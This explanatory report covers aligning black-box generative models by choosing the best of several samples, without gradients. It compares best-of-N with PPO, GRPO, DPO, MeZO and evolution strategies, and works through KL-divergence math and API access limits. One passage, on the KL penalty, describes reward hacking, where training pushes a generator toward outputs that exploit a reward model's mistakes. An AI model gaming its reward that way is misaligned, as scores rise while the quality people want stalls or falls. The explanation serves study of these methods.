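# Aligning black-box generative models by selecting among their samples, without gradients

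## The basics of generators, rewards and gradients

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other outputs in response to a request. In this report, aligning a model means making its outputs score higher on a stated preference or rule, as judged by people, a scoring model or an automatic check. Developers usually do this by training, which changes the numbers inside the model until better outputs become more likely. Selection instead leaves the model unchanged, draws several outputs for the same request, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one.

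Selection mostly interests people who have only black-box access, meaning they can send requests and receive outputs but cannot read or change the model's internals. Many companies are in this position. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use feedback it has collected from drivers to improve an in-car assistant built by another company.

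### The generator

Mathematically, a generator is a probability distribution over outputs, with a separate distribution for each prompt. The prompt, x, is the request, and a sample, y, is one output drawn from the distribution. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a whole reply is a product of token probabilities. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write it in this form:

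π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text so far and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training. An image generator is also a distribution over outputs, where x is a caption and y is a picture, though it usually produces the picture through a different sequence of steps.

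Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a different reply each time. A setting called temperature controls how much the replies vary. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, and a lower one favours the most likely tokens. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 94% and 6%. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the samples are essentially identical and selecting among them has no benefit.

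Suppose a firm runs its customer help desk by sending requests to another company's assistant through an API. The firm requires every reply to open with the customer's next step, before any apology or explanation. Only 10% of the assistant's replies do this, which means the generator puts a probability of 0.1 on replies that follow the rule and 0.9 on all others. For simplicity, assume these probabilities are the same for every prompt.

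### Where the score comes from

The most direct source of a score is a person who compares two outputs and picks the better one. People often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer themselves, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But their choices are noisy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), hired labellers who compared summaries of Reddit posts agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

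Nobody can read every candidate reply on a busy service, so developers train a reward model, which gives an output a numerical score that stands in for the true preference. The usual recipe assumes that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the first to the second. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the choices people made. Adding the same constant to every score changes none of the predictions, so only the differences between scores matter. This does not harm selection, since picking the best of several replies to one prompt requires only their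 order.

The true reward is the quality that people actually want, and the reward model only approximates it. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, a kind of text it was not trained on. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with one another (66.9%), but it still disagreed with them in about a third of comparisons.

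A verifier checks whether an output is correct and scores it 1 or 0. The standard examples are unit tests for code and proof checkers for mathematics. Liu and colleagues note that such scores are less noisy than human preferences but usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, leaving out qualities such as tone and helpfulness. The help desk could use a verifier to confirm that a reply contains a working link, but it would need a person, a reward model or a second language model acting as judge to decide whether the first sentence gives the customer a sensible next step.

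### Gradients and fine-tuning

A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model. Each number measures how much the training objective would change if that weight increased slightly. Training consists of computing the gradient, moving every weight a small step in the direction that improves the objective, and repeating this many times. Computing the gradient involves working backwards from the model's output through all of its layers, so it requires the weights and the intermediate values inside the network.

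Fine-tuning means continuing this process on a model that already works, with new data or a new objective. Four methods come up repeatedly.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. For each answer, it computes the log-probability that the model gives to each token, then follows the gradient that raises these log-probabilities.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own outputs. The trainer samples replies, scores them, and makes the tokens of better-than-expected replies more likely and those of worse ones less likely. PPO needs the probability of each token under both the current weights and the weights from just before the update, so that it can limit the size of each step. It usually also needs a second network, the value function, to estimate what score to expect.

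Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the second network. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average, but it still needs the token probabilities and their gradients. Liu and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained largely on problems that a verifier can check, among the systems that used GRPO.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of replies in which people have marked the better one, without a separate reward model. For each reply, it computes the log-probability under the model being trained and under a frozen copy of the original model. It then follows the gradient that raises the better reply's log-probability relative to the worse one's, with each measured as a difference from its value under the frozen copy.

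In PPO and GRPO, the score can come from any source, including a person or a unit test, because no gradient has to pass through the scorer. The gradient does pass through the generator's own probabilities, which an outside customer cannot access.

### The common goal

PPO, GRPO and DPO share a standard objective, although some training recipes alter it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, presents it as the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

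maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

E stands for the average over the model's outputs, π₀ is the original generator, π is the new one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Suppose a new version of the help-desk assistant follows the house rule in 90% of its replies, and nothing else about its writing has changed. The divergence from the original is then 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76 nats.

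The penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, training can push the generator towards outputs that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so that the score rises while the true reward stalls or falls. This is called over-optimization or reward hacking. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the generator from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

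The objective has an exact solution, which is the starting point for deriving DPO. The best distribution is obtained by multiplying the original probability of each output by e^(r/β), then rescaling so that the total is one. In the help desk example, suppose a reply gets a reward of 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if it does not. The solution for three values of β is as follows.

| β | Replies that follow the rule | KL from the original, in nats |
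|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 |

A weaker penalty increases compliance but also moves the model further from the original. How close a real training run comes to this solution depends on the optimizer and the data.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N is the simplest form of selection. It has three steps:

1. Send the same prompt to the generator N times and collect the N replies.
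2. Score each reply with the judge.
3. Return the reply with the highest score and discard the rest.

These steps require no gradients, weights or reply probabilities. The judge works on finished outputs, and the generator can be any system that returns varied answers. Liu and colleagues describe the procedure as a random search for a high-reward output under the model's own distribution, and add that it can be applied to a model already trained with PPO or DPO. A developer who has the weights can also train on the winning replies, as RAFT does. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, call best-of-N a widely used method for language models.

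### Early history

Best-of-N entered this field as a side experiment in reinforcement learning research. That research followed the method of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), in which people chose the best of four outputs, a reward model learned from their choices, and PPO trained the generator against the reward model with a KL penalty. The 2019 method used selection among samples only to produce training data.

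A year later, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI followed the same pattern for summaries. Training their larger model, with 6.7 billion weights, by reinforcement learning (PPO) took about 320 GPU-days. They also tried best-of-N, "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning" in which they drew N summaries from the supervised model at a temperature of 0.7 and kept the one the reward model scored highest. At equal average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries similar in quality, although PPO had moved further from the original model in KL divergence. This is weak evidence, because they mention the quality comparison only in passing and don't show the data. They also describe best-of-N as an inefficient way to optimize, and some of their tests drew as many as 2,048 samples per post.

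The clearest early success for selection came from *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which had a version of GPT-3 answer questions using a text-based web browser. *WebGPT* started from a model trained to imitate human demonstrations and used the same reward model to improve it in two ways, by selecting among its answers and by reinforcement learning. When the reward model picked the best of 64 answers, people preferred that answer to a single one from the starting model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning to those from the starting model 58% of the time. Combining the two methods brought little benefit over selection alone.

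Nakano and colleagues offered several possible explanations. Sixty-four attempts use far more computation per question than one. They also let the system visit many more websites and judge the findings with hindsight. The reward model had learned mostly from the outputs of imitation and selection, which may have made it harder for selection to exploit. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning of its settings, while best-of-N does not. The difference in computation when answering seriously limits the comparison. The result shows that, given enough computation for extra samples, selection could beat the reinforcement learning of the time.

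Both experiments are now history. They used models of the GPT-3 generation, and training has changed a great deal since, with large-scale reinforcement learning on verifiable problems now a standard part of many recipes. Lambert, whose text runs to November 2026, finds that for developers who can train, reinforcement learning continues to win out over simpler methods such as DPO and training on selected samples. The help-desk firm does not have that choice. For a customer in its position, the case for selection rests on four premises:

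1. The firm can draw several samples for the same prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. The generator has some coverage of the wanted outputs, meaning that it already gives them a useful amount of probability (10% at the help desk).
3. A judge can recognise a good output when one turns up among the samples.
4. The improvement is worth the money and waiting time that the extra samples and their scoring cost.

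## What each method needs to see of the model

Dong, Xiong and colleagues' *RAFT* (2023) is an early source for the claim that selection suits closed models. In the abstract of the first version, posted that April, they wrote that sample generation in RAFT is gradient-free and therefore compatible with black-box generators. The abstract of the later version omits this.

RAFT draws samples, keeps those with the highest reward and trains a model on them. Only the training step needs gradients. In the first version, the samples could come from any generator, including humans or GPT-4, alone or mixed with samples from the model in training. Nobody can compute a gradient through a human writer, so sampling can't depend on one. The training step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which requires gradient access to the model it changes. If a help-desk firm used another company's assistant as the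 generator, it would improve a second model of its own and leave the assistant unchanged.

The later version keeps the technical basis of the claim. Dong and colleagues point out that the sampling step need not record its operations for a backward pass. A developer can therefore load one model at a time, while PPO typically keeps four in memory. But in that version the samples come from the model being trained, so the method no longer uses a closed generator, which may be why the sentence was removed.

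### Four things called "gradient" or "gradient-free"

Papers use the word "gradient" for several different things, which causes some of the confusion. A toy version of the help-desk assistant helps to separate them. Suppose it has a single weight, θ, and follows the house rule with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). At θ = −2.2, p is about 10%, as before. A reply scores 1 if it follows the rule and 0 if not, so the expected reward is p.

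The most demanding kind of gradient is that of the reward through the sampler. The software treats the finished output as a function of the weights and works backwards from the score, through the judge, to every step that produced the output. This requires that a small change in the weights cause a small, computable change in the output and its score. It doesn't work for text generation because each token is a discrete draw. If the weights change slightly and the random numbers stay the same, the reply either stays the same or switches to a different one. Some image generators allow this gradient.

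PPO and GRPO use the gradient of an output's log-probability instead, an approach with the name policy gradient. It rests on this identity:

gradient of E[r(x, y)] = E[r(x, y) × gradient of log π(y | x)]

The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. In the toy model, the log-probability of a compliant reply has a gradient of 1 − p, or 0.9. Compliant replies turn up 10% of the time and the others score zero, so the average of the score times this gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The trainer needs the generator's weights to compute the 0.9. An API that returned the log-probability of compliance would give −2.3, but not how that value changes with each weight.

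Random perturbation estimates the same slope without calculus. Raising θ by 0.1 increases compliance to 10.91%, and lowering it by 0.1 reduces compliance to 9.11%. Dividing the difference of 1.8 percentage points by the 0.2 difference in θ again gives 0.09. Such methods, called gradient-free or zeroth-order, don't need backpropagation (the backward pass through the layers), but they do need someone who can change the weights and run the altered model.

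Selection neither estimates a gradient nor changes θ, so it is the only one of the four methods available to a customer who sees only the model's replies.

### Searching the weights by random perturbation

A real model has billions of weights, and testing them one at a time would take billions of runs. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, shift all of them at once. Each step of their method, MeZO, goes as follows:

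1. Draw a random direction z, with one random number for each weight.
2. Measure the training loss L at θ + εz and again at θ − εz, where ε is a small number.
3. Compute the slope along that direction, g = [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε.
4. Move the weights by −ηgz, where η is the step size.

The program regenerates the random numbers z from a saved seed instead of storing them, so training takes no more memory than running the model. On one 80-gigabyte GPU, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while ordinary fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer could train one with at most 2.7 billion.

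In exchange, MeZO needs many more steps, because each step gives information about only one random direction. On OPT-13B, a language model from Meta, Malladi and colleagues ran MeZO for 20,000 steps and ordinary fine-tuning for 625, although a MeZO step is much faster. MeZO came within one percentage point of fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It did less well in a later paper, *AdaMeZO* (2026), which proposes an improved variant. On a smaller model with 16 training examples per class, MeZO averaged 64.8% over six tasks, and gradient-based fine-tuning averaged 73.0%.

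MeZO can also optimize a goal with no usable gradient, such as the share of correct answers, but this can give worse results. When Malladi and colleagues trained a model to sort questions by topic, it reached 94.3% accuracy with the usual smooth loss and only 68.6% when they trained on accuracy directly.

Evolution strategies work on the same principle with more directions per step. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes the estimator behind MeZO as an evolution-style method with one direction and two evaluations. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use 30 randomly altered copies of the model. Every copy answers the training problems, always taking the most likely token so that differences in score come from the weights and not from luck in sampling. The program rescales the 30 rewards to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one,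 giving each copy a score Zₙ, and then updates the weights:

θ ← θ + α × (1/30) × Σ Zₙ εₙ

Here εₙ is the random change made to copy n, and α is the step size. The update moves the weights in the direction of changes that helped and away from those that hurt.

Qiu and colleagues tested this method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with arithmetic to hit a target. The method beat PPO and GRPO on all seven models they tried. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best GRPO run reached 51.3%.

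Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the comparison on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight pairings. The gap was usually three or four points, but it was 22 on Countdown with the smaller Llama model. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how well each team ran GRPO. On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GRPO's best score was 14.8% in the first paper and 56.4% in the second. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings and evaluation may be responsible. It looks doubtful that evolution strategies beat GRPO, but both teams' results support the claim that they can come close.

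In one experiment, training a model on Countdown with evolution strategies also lowered its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, by about 10% from its best level, while the score held steady under GRPO. After 500 steps, the evolved weights had moved roughly a thousand times as far from the original weights as GRPO's had. The experiment covered only one model and one skill it already had, and it used a population of 30. A larger population would make the updates less noisy.

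The help-desk firm can't use MeZO or an evolution strategy. Each step of these methods requires changing the weights, running the altered model and changing the weights again, which only the assistant's owner can do.

### Five levels of access

Knowing what a method requires you to see or control is more useful than knowing whether it is gradient-free. The table lists each main method under the lowest level of access that allows it.

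| Access to the generator | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Finished outputs only | Best-of-N with an outside judge; majority voting; rewriting the prompt; training another model on the outputs |
| Log-probabilities | Ranking replies by the generator's own probability; having the generator grade replies and reading its probability of "yes" |
| Control of partial outputs | Extending the best of several half-finished replies; with token probabilities as well, steering individual tokens |
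| Tuning run by the provider | Supervised, preference or reinforcement tuning, as far as the provider offers it |
| Weights | PPO, GRPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning on one's own machines; MeZO and evolution strategies; reward gradients through an image sampler |

A higher level of access does not always include the lower ones. A provider can tune a model for a customer while hiding every log-probability, and an API can return log-probabilities but not accept a half-written reply for the model to continue.

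Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) classify methods similarly in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*. They class best-of-N and majority voting (returning the most common answer) as methods that use only the model's outputs. GenARM and DeAL, which intervene during generation, need the raw token scores. Training a model to imitate its own best-of-N output requires access to its weights.

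Rewriting the prompt is the obvious first step for the help-desk firm. It needs no more access to the model than selection does, but which prompt is better can depend on how answers are selected. Mahmud and colleagues give an example with two questions. Prompt 1 gets the first question right 40% of the time and the second 90%, while Prompt 2 gets each right 62% of the time. With one sample per question, Prompt 1 is better, by 65% to 62%. With a majority vote over ten samples, Prompt 2 is better, by about 77% to 63%, because voting raises success rates that are above one half and lowers those that are below it. A customer who plans to sample many times should therefore compare prompts under the selection rule it will use.

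### Selection rules that need more than outputs

Some selection rules need log-probabilities even though their papers call them black-box. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) chooses among candidate replies and a safe refusal to maximize average helpfulness while keeping the average risk, relative to the refusal, under a fixed limit. It scores each reply by asking the generator whether the reply answers the question well and whether it is potentially harmful, then reading the log-probabilities of the single tokens YES and NO. If YES has a probability of 0.6 and NO has 0.2, the score is log(0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2)) = log(0.75).

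A customer whose API doesn't return these probabilities could estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the YES answers. With 100 repeats, the estimate of a 75% probability would have a standard error of about four percentage points. But a harm probability of one in a thousand would most likely produce no YES answers, and rare events matter a great deal on the logarithmic scale that *Safety Game* uses.

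The better remedy is to take the scores from an outside judge, which the method allows. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh tried this with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on 440 unsafe requests with 16 ready-made replies each. Their rule chose a safe reply for 419 requests, compared with 338 for the best simple cut-off on the same scores. In this form the method needs only finished outputs, so its place in the table depends on where the scores come from.

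RAFT similarly lets a developer subtract a KL penalty from each sample's reward before ranking, to keep the trained model close to the original. Computing the penalty requires the sample's log-probability under both the current and the original model. The developer has both models, but a customer selecting from a closed generator could not compute the penalty.

*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) uses the gradient of the reward model but needs none from the generator. During generation, the method measures how uncertain the generator is about the next token. Where uncertainty is high, it uses the gradient to pick a token likely to raise the score, inserts it and lets the generator continue. It does this several times and keeps the best-scoring segment. The generator does not need to be differentiable, and its weights don't change. But the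 method needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens and the ability to insert tokens into an unfinished reply, so it can't be used through an API that returns only complete replies.

Some models reason before they answer and hide the reasoning. Best-of-N still works with these models because the judge can score the visible reply, but a judge can't check each step of the reasoning when the steps are hidden. Anthropic returns at most a summary of Claude's reasoning. The full text comes only in encrypted form, which a customer can send back with the next message but cannot read.

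Hidden reasoning also changes what a log-probability means. If z stands for the reasoning, the probability of a visible answer is a sum over everything the model might have thought:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Log-probabilities for the visible tokens would give only P(y | x, z), the probability of the reply y given the prompt x and the one line of reasoning z that the model sampled. Once that reasoning has reached an answer, this probability can be close to 1, even if the model would reach the same answer in only a tenth of its attempts. A customer who ranked replies this way would learn little about which answer the model tends to give.

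### Three meanings of "aligning a black-box model"

The phrase can mean selection in the ordinary sense, filtering what a closed model returns. Filtering improves the service without changing the model, so anyone who sends the help-desk assistant a single request will still get a compliant reply one time in ten.

It can also mean training another model on the closed model's outputs, as in the first version of RAFT. The firm's new model may follow the rule in a single attempt, but it has its own abilities and weaknesses, and the provider may restrict training on the closed model's outputs.

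The provider can also tune the closed model for the customer. The customer uploads examples, pairs of replies or a scoring rule, and the provider computes the gradients on its own machines. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the reference page for its tuning service, lists commands for checking and running such scoring rules, which OpenAI calls graders. A customer could use this kind of service to run all of RAFT on a closed model, by sampling from it, selecting the best replies and uploading them as training examples.

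Claims about aligning closed models often don't specify which of these methods they refer to. Only filtering works with just an ordinary API. Tuning by the provider is the only method that changes the closed model itself.

### What the main APIs offered in late 2026

The documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic shows that access to their strongest models had narrowed to little more than finished outputs.

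OpenAI's developer reference page *Create chat completion* describes a parameter, n, that requests several replies to one prompt in a single call. Requests to newer models fail if they include n, even when it is set to 1. A customer can still draw N samples from these models, though less conveniently, by sending N requests.

The same page describes log-probabilities for each token of the reply, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers of those two models can neither see log-probabilities nor set the temperature.

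Anthropic likewise tells developers to omit temperature and related sampling settings for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which always have reasoning turned on. Both models also return an error if a developer supplies the start of a reply for them to continue. This rules out the simplest way to implement any method that builds on partial replies.

Best-of-N works under all of these restrictions, but it needs samples that differ. Without a temperature setting, a customer who finds the replies too similar cannot make them more random, but can vary the prompt instead. In one experiment, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh used four system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's request) to get candidates ranging from cautious to forthcoming.

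OpenAI is also phasing out its self-serve tuning service. It closed the service to new organizations on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be able to start new tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model.

Many of OpenAI's fine-tuned models will not be available for long. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one user wrote that supervised tuning was available only for GPT-4.1 models and reinforcement tuning only for o4-mini. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 for o4-mini and its tuned versions, and January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and their tuned versions. A GPT-4.1 model tuned in the first days of January 2027 would therefore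 be available for little more than a week. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity beyond a shutdown date.

After OpenAI's announcement, the software company Tessl wrote that business customers could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. This vendor's summary does not list the model versions, so the help-desk firm would have to ask whether the assistant it uses can be tuned. If it can't, the firm can switch to a model with downloadable weights and use any method in the table, or keep the assistant and select among its replies.

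## What choosing the best of N samples does to the output

Selecting among an assistant's replies changes the distribution of replies that customers see without changing the assistant's weights. In the help-desk example, 10% of replies follow the house rule. If the firm draws four replies and returns a compliant one if there is one, a customer gets a non-compliant reply only when all four break the rule, which happens 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Compliance therefore rises to 34% with four samples, 81% with 16 and 90% with 22.

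The generator and the selection rule together act as a new generator. Its distribution has an exact formula, so we can compare selection with training on the same scale.

### The best-of-N distribution

Suppose that no two replies ever get the same score, and let F(r) be the share of the generator's replies that score below r. A reply that beats 90% of the others has F = 0.9. For a particular reply to win, the other N − 1 samples must all score lower, which has probability F^(N−1). The winner could be any of the N samples, so the formula also has a factor of N:

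π_N(y | x) = N × F(r(x, y))^(N−1) × π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is a probability density, because ties are ruled out only if scores are continuous. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) uses this formula to compare best-of-N with trained models.

With four samples, a reply of median quality becomes half as likely as before (4 × 0.5³). A reply that beats 90% of the others becomes 2.9 times as likely, and the very best replies become four times as likely. F, the fraction of replies that a given reply beats, is never above 1, so best-of-N can't make any reply more than N times as likely as it was.

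The win rate is the chance that the returned reply beats a fresh one from the unmodified generator. It equals N/(N + 1), and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give a simple argument for this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If the generator produces N + 1 replies and the selector chooses from N of them, each of the N + 1 has the same chance of being the best. The selector loses only when the best reply is the one it wasn't given, which happens one time in N + 1.

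The KL divergence takes one more step. Let u be the returned reply's rank, F(r). For a fresh reply, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while for the winner it has density N × u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the winners:

KL(π_N ‖ π₀) = ln N + (N − 1) × E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the average of ln u among winners, which is −1/N. Both results hold for any prompt, generator and reward model, as long as there are no ties.

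| N | Win rate | KL from the original, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 3.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 8.21 |

For large N, the divergence is close to ln N − 1, so a shift of D nats needs about e^(D+1) samples. A shift of 3 nats needs about 55 samples, 5 nats about 400, and 10 nats about 60,000. Each additional nat multiplies the number of samples needed by about 2.7.

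These win rates hold only if the judge that picks the reply also decides which reply wins. For the best of 64 answers, the formula gives a win rate of 98.5%, but WebGPT achieved 68% when people judged the answers.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that KL divergence measures how strongly someone has selected among samples. Different selection rules can need different numbers of samples to reach the same divergence. Suppose the help-desk firm draws replies until one scores in the top 10%, then returns it. This takes ten draws on average and gives a divergence of −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, and a win rate of 95%. Best-of-N needs about 26 samples to reach the same divergence, with a win rate of 96%. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N gives the better trade-off between win rate and KL, while drawing until a threshold is met raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

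### Ties and repeated outputs

Language models produce discrete outputs, so the same output can appear more than once among the N samples. Beirami and colleagues proved that ln N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers had used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound, and that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. If no two outputs have the same score, the exact probability of returning y is the probability that all N samples score at most r(y), minus the probability that they all score less than r(y).

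A simple example is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at best return the better output every time, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula for it grows without limit as N increases. The win rate never exceeds 75%, because half of the comparisons are then ties, and a tie counts as half a win.

For long replies, the formula is usually accurate. If no single reply has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With 16 samples and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. For short factual answers, the formula can be clearly too high, as Beirami and colleagues found at about 20 samples when they tested Gemma 9B, a language model from Google, on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?"

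Coarse scores have the same effect even when every reply is unique. If the help-desk firm scores replies only by whether they follow the rule and breaks ties at random, best-of-16 moves the distribution by 1.42 nats instead of 1.84. No number of samples can move it by more than 2.30 nats, the shift at which every reply complies.

Beirami and colleagues also propose a more accurate estimate of the divergence, but it requires the generator's probability for the returned reply. A customer who sees only finished outputs can use only the upper bound. The bound errs on the safe side, so published comparisons that used it overstated how far best-of-N had moved from the original model.

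### The ideal solution

The exact solution of the KL-penalized training objective, written π\* here, is the original distribution reweighted by e^(r/β). A short proof, which *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) restates, shows why nothing does better. If Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the original generator's outputs, then for any distribution π:

E[r] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) = β × ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

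The first term on the right is the same for every π. The second term subtracts a divergence that is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. As β falls from a large value towards zero, π\* traces out a frontier, which is the highest average reward that any method can reach at each KL divergence.

Best-of-N and the ideal solution both multiply the original probabilities by a factor that grows with the score. The factor is e^(r/β)/Z for the ideal solution and N × F^(N−1) for best-of-N. Because F^(N−1) equals e^((N−1) × ln F), best-of-N is exactly the ideal solution for a different reward, ln F(r), with a penalty of β = 1/(N − 1). Gui and colleagues describe best-of-N as essentially what reinforcement learning would produce after such a transformation of the reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares the best-of-N and ideal densities to find when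 they coincide.

The transformation keeps the order of the replies but changes the distances between them. On the scale of ln F, the 1st and 2nd percentiles are as far apart as the 50th and 100th. Best-of-N therefore strongly avoids bad replies but distinguishes less sharply among good ones, and it ignores how much better one reply is than the next.

The loss in reward depends on how the scores are distributed. The table compares best-of-4 with the ideal at the same KL divergence, for four kinds of score. The last column gives best-of-4's improvement over a single sample as a share of the ideal's improvement.

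| Scores | Best-of-4 | Ideal at the same KL | Share of the ideal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, 10% yes | 34% yes | 34% yes | 100% |
| Percentile rank, which gives the win rate | 0.800 | 0.804 | 99% |
| Normal (bell-shaped) | +1.03 standard deviations | +1.13 standard deviations | 91% |
| Three outputs, the best one rare | 0.239 | 0.318 | 66% |

With a yes-or-no score, best-of-N is always on the frontier, because the only choice is how often the answer is yes. The percentile row reflects the main theoretical result of Gui and colleagues, that best-of-N is almost optimal for win rate. By 16 samples, it is within about a hundredth of a percentage point of the ideal.

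The last row uses an example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). Three outputs have probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 raises the probability of the second output from 20% to 50%, because it often has the highest reward of the four samples. The ideal distribution keeps that output at about 19% and shifts probability to the third, whose reward is five times as high.

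### Soft best-of-N

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes a method that takes the size of the rewards into account. The method draws N replies as before, but picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the reply's reward. If two candidates have rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5, it returns the better one 88% of the time.

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that connect this method to the others. As β shrinks towards zero with N fixed, soft best-of-N becomes ordinary best-of-N. As N grows with β fixed, it approaches the ideal solution for that β. The divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/N, and no faster rate can be guaranteed in general. In the example with three outputs, 50 samples bring soft best-of-N within 0.035 nats of the ideal in the table.

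The guarantee is weak for strong optimization. For rewards between 0 and 1, 16 samples guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 nats only if β is about 0.5 or higher. A smaller β puts more weight on rare, high-scoring outputs, which a small batch often won't contain.

Soft best-of-N can also waste samples. At β = 0.5, the ideal version of the help-desk assistant follows the rule in 45% of its replies. Soft best-of-N reaches 25% with four samples, 39% with 16 and 44% with 100. Ordinary best-of-N reaches 47% with six, and with a yes-or-no score it is on the frontier. The soft version also depends on the scale of the judge's scores. Doubling every score doesn't change which reply is best, but it changes the odds in a soft draw. The main practical argument for soft best-of-N is that it may limit the damage from a flawed reward model.

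### Apple's test against the frontier

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, Apple, December 4, 2026) compares best-of-N and three training methods with an estimate of the frontier.

The estimate needs no training, because the ideal solution is only a reweighting of the original outputs:

1. Draw 10,000 replies to each prompt from the original model and score them.
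2. Choose a value of β and give each reply a weight of e^(r/β).
3. Take the weighted average of the scores, which estimates the ideal solution's reward. The same weights also give its KL divergence.
4. Repeat for values of β between 0.01 and 10 to trace the curve.

The theory behind this includes an exact formula for the ideal gain in reward:

gain = β × [KL(π\* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π\*)]

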